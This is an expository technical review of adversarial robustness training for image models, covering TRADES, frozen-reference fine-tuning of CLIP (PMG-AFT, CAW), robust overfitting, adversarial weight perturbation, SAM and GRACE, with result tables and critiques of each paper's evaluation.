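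### What β did on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by training a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with ten values of β at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Six of these values are enough to show the pattern. The robust figures were measured against 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
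| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased the network's robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 added 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. In the last step, from 4 to 5, clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points while robust accuracy rose by 0.4, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

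With a larger network of the type Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES at β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, slightly better than the published PGD-AT model's 87.3% and 47.0% under the same attack. At β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% and 56.6%. Raising the number of PGD steps in the attack from 20 to 1,000 lowered that robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also used TRADES to win the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box contest with about 2,000 submissions.

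These numbers are out of date, but developers still use the TRADES loss and can combine it with AWP. Its β parameter still directly controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

### TRADES on image-text models

Very few published studies seem to apply unmodified TRADES to CLIP's zero-shot classifier or to a larger image-text model. The closest study is *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which compares TRADES with PGD-AT on 40 pre-trained vision networks and six classification datasets. Three of the networks are CLIP vision encoders trained on public image-text data, and two more are CLIP encoders that their developers later fine-tuned on ImageNet.

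TRADES did better than PGD-AT overall, and clearly better on the largest networks, which had 80 to 90 million parameters. The study provides limited evidence about CLIP for two reasons. It replaced the text encoder with a newly trained linear layer, so the resulting models are ordinary classifiers for a fixed set of classes. It also used the same attack for both methods, ten steps of APGD on the label loss at 4/255, instead of the attack in the original TRADES algorithm.

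*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that most research on adversarial training concerns supervised image classifiers, and that the compute it requires makes it hard to scale to CLIP. Compute alone doesn't explain why TRADES is less common on CLIP, since it needs only slightly more than PGD-AT, which researchers do run on the model. A more likely reason is that a pre-trained model provides a competent reference before adversarial training begins, and TRADES had no such reference.

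Losses similar to TRADES are common in prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) cites TRADES as the inspiration for its loss and adds a frozen copy of CLIP to limit overfitting. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) combines a loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Increasing the penalty's weight steadily lowered clean accuracy and gradually raised robust accuracy, the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

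### A frozen model as the reference

In TRADES, the reference prediction comes from the model being trained, which can reduce the penalty by making that prediction less confident. A frozen reference model removes this option. Suppose a frozen model in the two-class example gives the true class 0.9 on the unaltered image, and the penalty compares each attacked prediction with this fixed value. The penalty is then 0.226 for both Model A and Model B, so Model A, which has the lower label loss, has the lower total loss at every β.

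Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, had already used a normally trained model in this role. They studied robust self-training, which other researchers had introduced in 2019. The method pulls the robust model's predictions on extra unlabelled images towards those of the normally trained model. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, though some of the gain may come from the additional images.

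With CLIP, an ordinary model is already available before adversarial fine-tuning begins. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its method, PMG-AFT, around a frozen copy of that model. The method starts from TeCoA, an earlier method that amounts to PGD-AT on CLIP's zero-shot classification loss with the text encoder frozen. TeCoA makes CLIP more robust, but it overfits to the fine-tuning dataset, and clean accuracy drops on other datasets.

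Write $p_\theta$ for the model under training, $p_0$ for the original CLIP, $x$ for the unaltered image and $x'$ for the attacked one. The PMG-AFT loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x') + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The α term penalizes differences between the trained model's prediction for the attacked image and the original CLIP's prediction for the same attacked image. The β term penalizes differences between the trained model's predictions for the attacked and unaltered images, as TRADES does, but with the arguments of the KL divergence reversed. The attack maximizes the label loss, and α and β are both 1.

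The original CLIP is easy to fool, but its predictions on attacked images can still guide training because PGD computes the perturbation against the model being trained. At the first update the two models are identical, so the attack fools both and the α term is zero. As the trained weights diverge from the original ones, the perturbations presumably transfer less well to the original CLIP, and its predictions become more useful as a reference.

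Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP B/32 on TinyImageNet, a set of 200 everyday categories, and tested it on that dataset and fifteen others. They also added the terms one at a time. These are averages over all sixteen datasets, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% |
| TeCoA (α = 0, β = 0) | 47.0% | 27.0% |
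| Frozen reference added (α = 1, β = 0) | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| PMG-AFT (α = 1, β = 1) | 55.7% | 32.0% |

The frozen reference recovered 11.3 points of clean accuracy and added only 1.5 points of robust accuracy. The self-consistency term added 3.6 points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The two-class example suggests why. With the arguments in this order, the β term is 0.311 for Model A and 0.023 for Model B. PMG-AFT has no label loss on the unaltered image to offset this difference, so the less confident model has the lower loss at any positive β.

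The form of the penalty also affected accuracy. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced KL divergence on the predictions with Euclidean distance, clean accuracy fell to 48.2% and robust accuracy to 27.2%. Penalizing Euclidean distance between internal features lowered them further, to 38.3% and 22.9%. The extra forward passes increased the time per epoch from 551 to 849 seconds.

The absolute figures may be unreliable. Undefended CLIP got 17.4% of attacked images right on average and 67.8% on STL-10, a set of ten common categories, both too high for a model with no defence. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, its average dropped to 1.7%, so the PGD attack was evidently weak. The AutoAttack results are more reliable, and PMG-AFT still does better on them, at 17.9% against 10.3% for TeCoA. The clean evaluation on Caltech101 also seems faulty, because the original CLIP scores only 32.4% there,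 while Fu and Zhang measured 85.7% with the same encoder.

The frozen reference doesn't fully prevent overfitting either. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* compared a PMG-AFT model fine-tuned on ImageNet with a rival model trained on captioned web images. The PMG-AFT model had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet (39.4% against 31.2%), but averaged slightly lower on four ImageNet variants with different kinds of images (19.7% against 20.6%).

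### Weighting the penalty by difficulty

PMG-AFT gives every image the same weight. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, argue that this wastes effort on images that the model already handles well under attack. Their method, Confidence-Aware Weighting (CAW), multiplies the KL term by the probability that the model withholds from the true class:

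$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x') + \alpha\,\big(1 - p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \beta\,\|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x')\|_2,$$

with α = 2 and β = 1. Here $f_\theta$ and $f_0$ are the trained and the original vision encoders. If the model still gives the true class 0.9 under attack, the weight on the KL term is 0.1. If it gives the true class only 0.2, the weight is 0.8.

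CAW takes its reference prediction from the original CLIP on the unaltered image, where CLIP is usually right. PMG-AFT uses the original CLIP on the attacked image. In CAW, the attacked image reaches the frozen encoder only through the last term, which keeps the features of the two encoders close together. The three designs compare as follows:

| Method | Label loss on | Reference prediction from | Attack maximizes |
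|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Unaltered image | Trained model, unaltered image | KL term |
| PMG-AFT | Attacked image | Original CLIP, attacked image; trained model, unaltered image | Label loss |
| CAW | Attacked image | Original CLIP, unaltered image | Label loss |

The CAW loss doesn't include the trained model's prediction on the unaltered image, so Models A and B would score the same on the first two terms, and CAW doesn't directly push the model to become less confident on clean images. Clean accuracy has to carry over from what the model learns on the attacked images, which differ from the originals by at most one pixel level at this budget.

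Naghavian and Tavassolipour put the attacked prediction first in the KL divergence, as PMG-AFT does. This order heavily penalizes the model for giving probability to classes that have almost none in the reference. If the reference gives the true class 0.999 and the attacked prediction gives it 0.5, the divergence is 2.76 in this order and 0.69 in the TRADES order. They found that this order produced more robust models.

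They trained on TinyImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255 and tested on fifteen datasets at the same budget, again with CLIP B/32:

| Model | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 44.2% | 28.9% | 27.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 47.3% | 33.2% | 31.6% |
| CAW | 53.8% | 34.9% | 33.5% |

CAW's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than PMG-AFT's, and its robust accuracy is about two points higher. CAW used 16.0 gigabytes of memory, compared with 18.4 for PMG-AFT, and training took about the same time.

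Ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, with no attack, lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by 12.3 points. The total loss was 17.5 points with PMG-AFT and 11.0 with CAW. Much of the loss that seems to come from making the model robust in these experiments may therefore come from fine-tuning a general model on 200 categories. On a dataset of aircraft models, for instance, accuracy fell from 20.3% to 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 9.4% with CAW.

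Adversarial fine-tuning also makes the encoder less sensitive to noise, which ordinary accuracy figures don't show. When *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) added random noise to clean images, adversarially fine-tuned encoders responded to it much less than the original encoder did. A penalty for changed predictions should have this effect, but an encoder that is less sensitive to small differences between pixels may also miss fine detail that matters for the answer.

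The evidence that weighting by difficulty helps is weaker than the overall results suggest. In Naghavian and Tavassolipour's ablation, the label loss alone gave 45.6% clean accuracy and 30.4% under 100-step PGD. The weighted KL term raised these to 51.5% and 33.6%, and the feature term raised them to 53.7% and 34.9%. But the ablation has no version with an unweighted KL term, so the gain could come mostly from the frozen reference rather than the weights.

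The comparison with PMG-AFT is also indirect, because Naghavian and Tavassolipour took the baseline results from an earlier paper. When they trained with the label loss alone, which is essentially TeCoA's loss, their model scored 1.5 points higher under PGD than the TeCoA result they quote. Differences in training settings could therefore account for much of CAW's 1.7-point lead over PMG-AFT under that attack.

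CAW's lead in robust accuracy also seems to disappear at larger budgets. Naghavian and Tavassolipour report averages over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 of 19.5% for CAW and 19.3% for PMG-AFT. But their individual results for PMG-AFT average 19.7%, which would put it slightly ahead. If so, CAW must trail by about a point at the two larger budgets, since it leads at 1/255.

### How large the gain from a frozen reference is

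PMG-AFT beats TeCoA on average in three separate sets of results, but the margins vary widely. The third set comes from *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). On seven of the paper's datasets, including ImageNet, pets, flowers and cars, PMG-AFT averaged 40.5% clean accuracy and TeCoA 38.3%. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT averaged 26.2% and TeCoA 23.6%.

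| Results from | Clean gain over TeCoA | Robust gain over TeCoA | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 8.7 points | 7.6 points | AutoAttack |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour | 3.1 points | 4.3 points | AutoAttack |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 2.1 points | 2.6 points | 10-step PGD |

The paper that introduced the method reports the largest gains, which is common in this literature. The datasets and training settings also differ, and they clearly matter a great deal. Two results for PMG-AFT fine-tuned on ImageNet differ so much that they must come from different training recipes. Liu, Liu and colleagues report 36.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, far below the original CLIP's 59.7%, while *Finetune Like You Pretrain* found that the fine-tuned model did better than the original CLIP.

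A frozen reference can also preserve much more clean accuracy than PMG-AFT does, but with lower robust accuracy. FARE, the method of *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels and penalizes only the distance between the attacked image's embedding and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. On the same seven datasets, it averaged 51.3% clean accuracy, almost 11 points more than PMG-AFT, and 19.4% robust accuracy, nearly 7 points less.

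## Adversarial weight perturbation and flatter solutions

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the model's weights before computing the training gradient. It can leave the loss unchanged, whereas TRADES and its successors change what the model has to predict on an attacked image. AWP mainly addresses a form of overfitting that affects both PGD-AT and TRADES.

### Robust overfitting

Longer adversarial training can reduce robust test accuracy, whereas longer ordinary training rarely hurts test accuracy, even once the network has memorized its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They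 named this robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the training attack still finds harmful perturbations, but the model's resistance to them carries over less and less to new images.

They found the same decline on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
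| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust model. Their final figure is an average over epochs whose results differed widely.

TRADES also overfits. In their rerun, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, against 47.0% for the published PGD-AT model. With early stopping, PGD-AT reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack, so most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from the difference in when training stopped.

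Rice and colleagues picked that checkpoint by its test accuracy, which is slightly unfair, but on a smaller network, picking it with 1,000 held-out training images gave a result only 0.2 points lower. Training to the end with penalties on large weights or either of two kinds of data augmentation did worse than early stopping. Larger networks reached higher peak robustness but also overfitted. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave a clear improvement, to 59.8%.

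Robust overfitting may be avoidable in principle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks can fit their attacked training data almost perfectly and still generalize well. The proof requires conditions on data quality, class separation and perturbation size. It shows that such networks exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

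### Sharp and flat minima

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, connected robust overfitting to how quickly the adversarial loss rises when the weights change. A ResNet-18 they trained with PGD-AT for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 ended with 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images. They note that the gap between training and test accuracy in ordinary training is always below ten points.

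At intervals during training, Wu et al. (2020) measured how the adversarial loss changed as they moved the weights in a random direction. They reran PGD at every point because perturbations computed for the original weights are less effective against the shifted ones and would understate the loss. Before robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, the loss stayed nearly flat along these directions. Afterwards it became steeper as the gap between training and test accuracy grew. The pattern also appeared with other networks, datasets and learning-rate schedules.

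A simple example shows why steepness could matter. Suppose a model has one weight and training can end at either of two minima, each with an adversarial loss of 0.50. The curvature $c$ (the second derivative of the loss) is 40 at one minimum and 4 at the other. Shifting the weight by $v$ changes the loss to about $0.50 + \tfrac{1}{2}cv^2$:

| | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 40 | 4 |
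| Loss at the minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss after a shift of 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Gradient after a shift of 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The loss surface is slightly different for test images, so its minimum is probably in a different place. If that minimum is 0.1 away, the test loss is 0.70 at the sharp training minimum and 0.52 at the flat one. Ordinary training doesn't favor either one, because both have the same training loss and zero gradient. If training computes the gradient at the shifted weight, each update at the sharp minimum is ten times as large as at the flat one, which makes the model less likely to settle there.

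Robust test accuracy depends on how well a model fits the training data as well as on flatness. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early-stopped PGD-AT had the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, but not the highest robust test accuracy. It reached only 60% robust accuracy on the training images. The example has a similar trade-off. If the sharp minimum had a loss of 0.40, it would be better than the flat one for any shift below about 0.075. A larger shift during training favours flatter solutions, even if they fit the training data less well.

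### How AWP updates the weights

AWP trains against the worst small shift in the weights as well as the worst change to each image:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v, x_i + \delta_i, y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

Each image has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all images share the weight perturbation $v$. In each layer, the size of $v$ is limited to a fraction γ of the layer's norm, the length of its weight vector. With γ = 0.005, the weights of a layer with a norm of 20 can move by at most 0.1.

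A relative limit is necessary because weights differ in scale between layers. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. A fixed limit would have a different effect on the original and rescaled networks, even though they compute the same function.

One update of PGD-AT with AWP runs as follows:

1. Run PGD on each image in the batch, as in ordinary PGD-AT.
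2. Compute the gradient of the batch's adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and move each layer in the direction that raises the loss, by γ times its norm.
3. Compute the gradient again at these perturbed weights, using the same attacked images.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

For a learning rate η and attacked images $x'$, the update is therefore

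$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta + v, x', y),$$

where training treats $v$ as a constant. To combine AWP with TRADES, the developer uses the KL attack in step 1 and the full TRADES loss in steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 adds one forward and one backward pass. With ten PGD steps, an update takes 12 pairs of passes instead of 11, or about 9% more compute. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time. Taking five or ten steps on the weights instead of one gave almost the same robust accuracy, and alternating repeatedly between attacking the images and attacking the weights helped only a little.

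The direction of the shift matters. Random shifts had to be as large as the weights themselves (γ = 1) to flatten the loss as much as AWP did at γ = 0.005. At that size, they made the network so hard to train that robust test accuracy fell.

Wu and colleagues' experiments weaken their theoretical argument for AWP. The argument relies on a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound depends on the average rise in loss under random weight shifts. AWP limits this average by reducing the worst-case rise, which the average can't exceed. But small random shifts barely changed the loss in the experiments, so the bound doesn't explain why small adversarial shifts help so much.

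### Gains over PGD-AT and TRADES

AWP almost eliminated robust overfitting in Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.6% | 52.8% | 44.4% |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 82.0% | 55.4% | 54.7% |

AWP raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the last checkpoint but only 2.6 at the best one, where PGD-AT already benefits from early stopping. It also lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 3.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. On SVHN, both robust and clean accuracy improved, perhaps because images of house numbers are simpler than other photographs.

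*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes most of AWP's benefit to a reduction in robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones reduced it. The paper's explanation is that the network then uses too much of its capacity to withstand changes in its own weights. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the loss was flattest at γ = 0.02, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and test images.

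AWP cost less clean accuracy on the larger wide residual networks that Wu and colleagues trained with γ = 0.005:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 85.6% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.4% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Pre-trained model, fine-tuned | 87.9% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
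| Pre-trained model, fine-tuned with AWP | 88.3% | 61.4% | 57.4% |

Wu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each attack, so all the robust accuracy figures are slightly too high. AWP also improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so it probably did not merely make PGD less effective. With AWP, TRADES gained 3.1 points of robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy, while PGD-AT gained 1.4 points and lost half a point of clean accuracy.

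The last two rows are the closest to how developers adapt CLIP, because adversarial training there starts from an existing model. In that case, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points. It helped least with robust self-training, probably because the extra unlabelled images used in that method had already reduced overfitting. It added only 0.5 points under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

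### Sharpness-aware minimization

Researchers use almost the same update in ordinary training, where it is known as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed to minimize the highest training loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights. With $g$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, SAM computes

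$$v = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta + v, x, y).$$

If the pixel budget in AWP is zero, AWP and SAM differ only in how they measure the shift. SAM usually sets one distance for the whole network (Foret and colleagues suggest a default of 0.05), while AWP sets a limit for each layer. SAM ignores how $v$ depends on the weights. When Foret and colleagues included that dependence in an initial experiment, the results got worse.

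On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered the clean error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%. Each SAM update needs two backward passes instead of one, so Foret and colleagues trained the ordinary runs for twice as many epochs to keep the comparison fair. The extra pass roughly doubles ordinary training time but adds little to adversarial training, where the PGD steps already take most of the time.

### GRACE: weight perturbation on CLIP

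Few published studies seem to use AWP on multimodal models. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* sorts existing defences of CLIP into adversarial fine-tuning, adversarial prompt tuning and test-time methods that don't train the model, and doesn't list weight perturbation as a category. One reason may be that AWP reduces overfitting but doesn't necessarily stop the model from forgetting its pre-trained knowledge, because a flat minimum can still be far from the original weights. Adversarial training of CLIP has to prevent both, as Naghavian and Tavassolipour point out.

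Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, combine weight perturbation with two measures against forgetting. Their method, GRACE, has three parts.

The first part of GRACE is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of CLIP's weight matrices $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices. GRACE uses a rank of 64, so the correction to a 768-by-768 matrix has 98,304 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. This limits how the model can change, which should help it stay close to the original CLIP.

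The second part is a low-rank version of AWP. During training, GRACE adds an adversarial correction to each matrix:

$$W = W_0 + BA + B_{\text{adv}}A_{\text{adv}}.$$

The rank of the adversarial correction is the number of independent directions in which it can alter the layer's output. GRACE gives a higher rank, up to 4, to layers where the loss has higher curvature. Computing exact curvature takes too much computation, so GRACE estimates it with a running average of squared gradients and updates the ranks every 1,000 iterations. In CLIP B/32, only some of the middle and later layers ever received a perturbation, and the first four and the last received none. A separate, more direct measurement found higher curvature in roughly the same layers that were perturbed.

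The third part is a feature-alignment loss. GRACE computes three embeddings of each image, all of length 1. One comes from the unaltered image, one from the attacked image and one from the model with perturbed weights. It arranges their cosine similarities in a 3-by-3 matrix $G$ and adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{GV}} = \sqrt{|\det G|},$$

which is the volume of the box with slanted sides that the three vectors span. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.17. If every pair has 0.5, it is about 0.71.

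However, the volume is also zero when all three vectors lie in one plane, as they always do when two of them are identical. So if the weight perturbation doesn't change an embedding, the penalty is essentially zero no matter how far the pixel attack moves that embedding. In that case, only the other losses train the model to resist the attack.

The full loss is the sum of the label loss on clean images, a weighted label loss on attacked images with perturbed model weights, and the weighted alignment penalty. Like TRADES but unlike PMG-AFT, GRACE directly rewards correct answers on clean images.

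### Accuracy on ImageNet

Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP B/32 on ImageNet for 50 epochs, with ten-step PGD at 4/255. They then tested it on ImageNet and on eight other datasets that the fine-tuning hadn't used. These are their results at the same budget:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Eight datasets, clean | Eight datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.35% | 0.00% | 59.31% | 0.00% |
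| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 0.00% | 57.21% | 0.00% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 38.75% | 20.78% |
| FARE | 47.38% | 13.94% | 44.66% | 19.01% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 26.80% | 45.18% | 22.00% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 59.61% | 21.10% |

GRACE's clean accuracy was 16.0 points higher than PMG-AFT's on ImageNet and 14.4 points higher on the other datasets. It was almost as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. GRACE's robust accuracy was about a point lower than PMG-AFT's in both tests. Chopra and colleagues label the test AutoAttack but ran only APGD with cross-entropy loss, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so true robustness could be lower for every model in the table.

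They nevertheless report that GRACE substantially outperforms earlier methods in adversarial accuracy, averaging 22.4% against 19.6% for PMG-AFT. Three of the average's four components are accuracies under pixel attack: on ImageNet, on three ImageNet variants with other kinds of images, and on the eight other datasets. The fourth is clean accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus, two sets of difficult but unaltered images, so the undefended CLIP averages 8.8% even though pixel attacks reduce its other three accuracies to zero.

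Without the fourth component, GRACE averages 22.4% and PMG-AFT averages 22.6%, so GRACE's gain is in clean accuracy. That gain would still be valuable, because every other adversarially trained model in the comparison lost at least 14 points of clean accuracy on the eight datasets.

Chopra and colleagues also report similar averages on other kinds of images for GRACE (57.0%) and the original CLIP (57.4%), but these averages include some losses. Clean accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, while it rose from 56.5% to 62.6% on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set in the style of the original ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the same pattern, with 60.9% on ImageNet-R, so most of that loss probably comes from specializing on ImageNet photographs.

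Results for CLIP B/16, which divides images into smaller patches than B/32, are similar. On ImageNet, GRACE reached 82.3% clean and 32.4% robust accuracy, while PMG-AFT reached 68.5% and 33.6%. Averaged over the three pixel-attack tests, GRACE was slightly ahead, at 33.3% against 32.0%. The paper doesn't explain why ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised B/16's clean accuracy on satellite images from 54.7% to 68.5% but lowered B/32's from 45.3% to 41.2%.

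### Where the clean accuracy comes from

A comparison with other methods that train only a small number of parameters suggests that much of GRACE's clean accuracy has little to do with weight perturbation. Chopra and colleagues tested TeCoA with LoRA, and PMG-AFT with trainable visual prompts in place of changes to the encoder's weights. The adversarial column below is their four-part average:

| Method | ImageNet, clean | "Average adversarial" |
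|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| TeCoA with LoRA | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 19.6% |
| PMG-AFT with visual prompts | 70.0% | 22.7% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 22.4% |

Training fewer parameters raised PMG-AFT's clean accuracy by 11.8 points and reduced GRACE's lead from 16.0 points to 4.2. Both alternatives matched GRACE's adversarial score without weight perturbation.

The ablation adds GRACE's parts to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning:

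| Variant | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | "Average adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| With alignment loss | 72.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| With weight perturbation, no adaptive ranks | 71.0% | 53.0% | 17.2% |
| With weight perturbation, adaptive ranks | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
| Full GRACE | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

Adapting the ranks to curvature added 5.0 points to the adversarial score and 1.5 to clean accuracy. Adding the alignment loss to that version mostly helped clean accuracy, raising it by 1.7 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on other datasets. But the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of weight perturbation. GRACE perturbs the weights on images that PGD has already attacked, so the attacked images alone could explain the rise from 8.2% to 17.2%. Testing this would require a version with the same clean loss and PGD attack but unperturbed weights.

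The experiments that vary the settings provide better evidence. Raising the maximum rank of the weight perturbation from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy on ImageNet from 23.1% to 26.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 74.3% to 73.7%. Each run used the same pixel attack, so the weight perturbation seems to contribute some robustness. The paper gives no error ranges for these figures.

Chopra and colleagues also argue that weight perturbation prepares CLIP for new kinds of images. They found that it moves embeddings an average distance of 6.9, about as far as real changes in image type do (6.6). But the two shifts could be in different directions, and the ablation is evidence against the claim. Weight perturbation with adaptive ranks lowered clean accuracy on other datasets by a point compared with LoRA alone, and adding the alignment loss recovered more than that point.

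### Weight drift and curvature

Chopra and colleagues attribute the loss of zero-shot accuracy to weight drift, the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights from their original values. They express it as a fraction of the original weights' norm and report a correlation of −0.82 with zero-shot accuracy. The eight pairs of values they publish give about −0.71. Here TPGM and WiSE-FT are fine-tuning methods that keep a model close to its original weights, and LAAT is another adversarial method:

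| Method | Weight drift | Change in zero-shot accuracy from original CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 0.08 | +1.1 points |
| GRACE | 0.09 | +0.3 points |
| TPGM | 0.11 | −1.1 points |
| PMG-AFT | 0.13 | −14.1 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 | −2.1 points |
| LAAT | 0.41 | −15.9 points |
| FARE | 0.43 | −14.7 points |
| TeCoA | 0.47 | −20.6 points |

Staying close to the original weights may help CLIP keep its zero-shot accuracy, but it evidently doesn't guarantee it. PMG-AFT and ordinary fine-tuning don't fit the pattern. PMG-AFT moved the weights only slightly further than TPGM did but lost 14.1 points, while ordinary fine-tuning moved them almost three times as far as PMG-AFT and lost 2.1. Except for GRACE, the drop in accuracy is better predicted by whether a method trained on attacked images than by how far it moved the weights.

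The evidence that flatter minima account for GRACE's advantage is also weak. Chopra and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. It was 3.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 1.8 for TeCoA and 1.6 for GRACE, in the units of their table. (The units in the text differ by a factor of ten, which doesn't affect the order.) TeCoA doesn't perturb the weights, yet its loss was nearly as flat as GRACE's, and it had the lowest zero-shot accuracy of all. The measurement covers only the parameters that each method trains, so it probably compares GRACE's small adapters with TeCoA's entire encoder, and even the small difference between the two is hard to interpret.

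## Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Robust versions of CLIP usually start from OpenAI's released weights and add a short run of adversarial training. *Robust CLIP* used two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps, which took about 28 million forward and backward passes over single images. That is about 0.2% of the 12.8 billion passes in OpenAI's original training.

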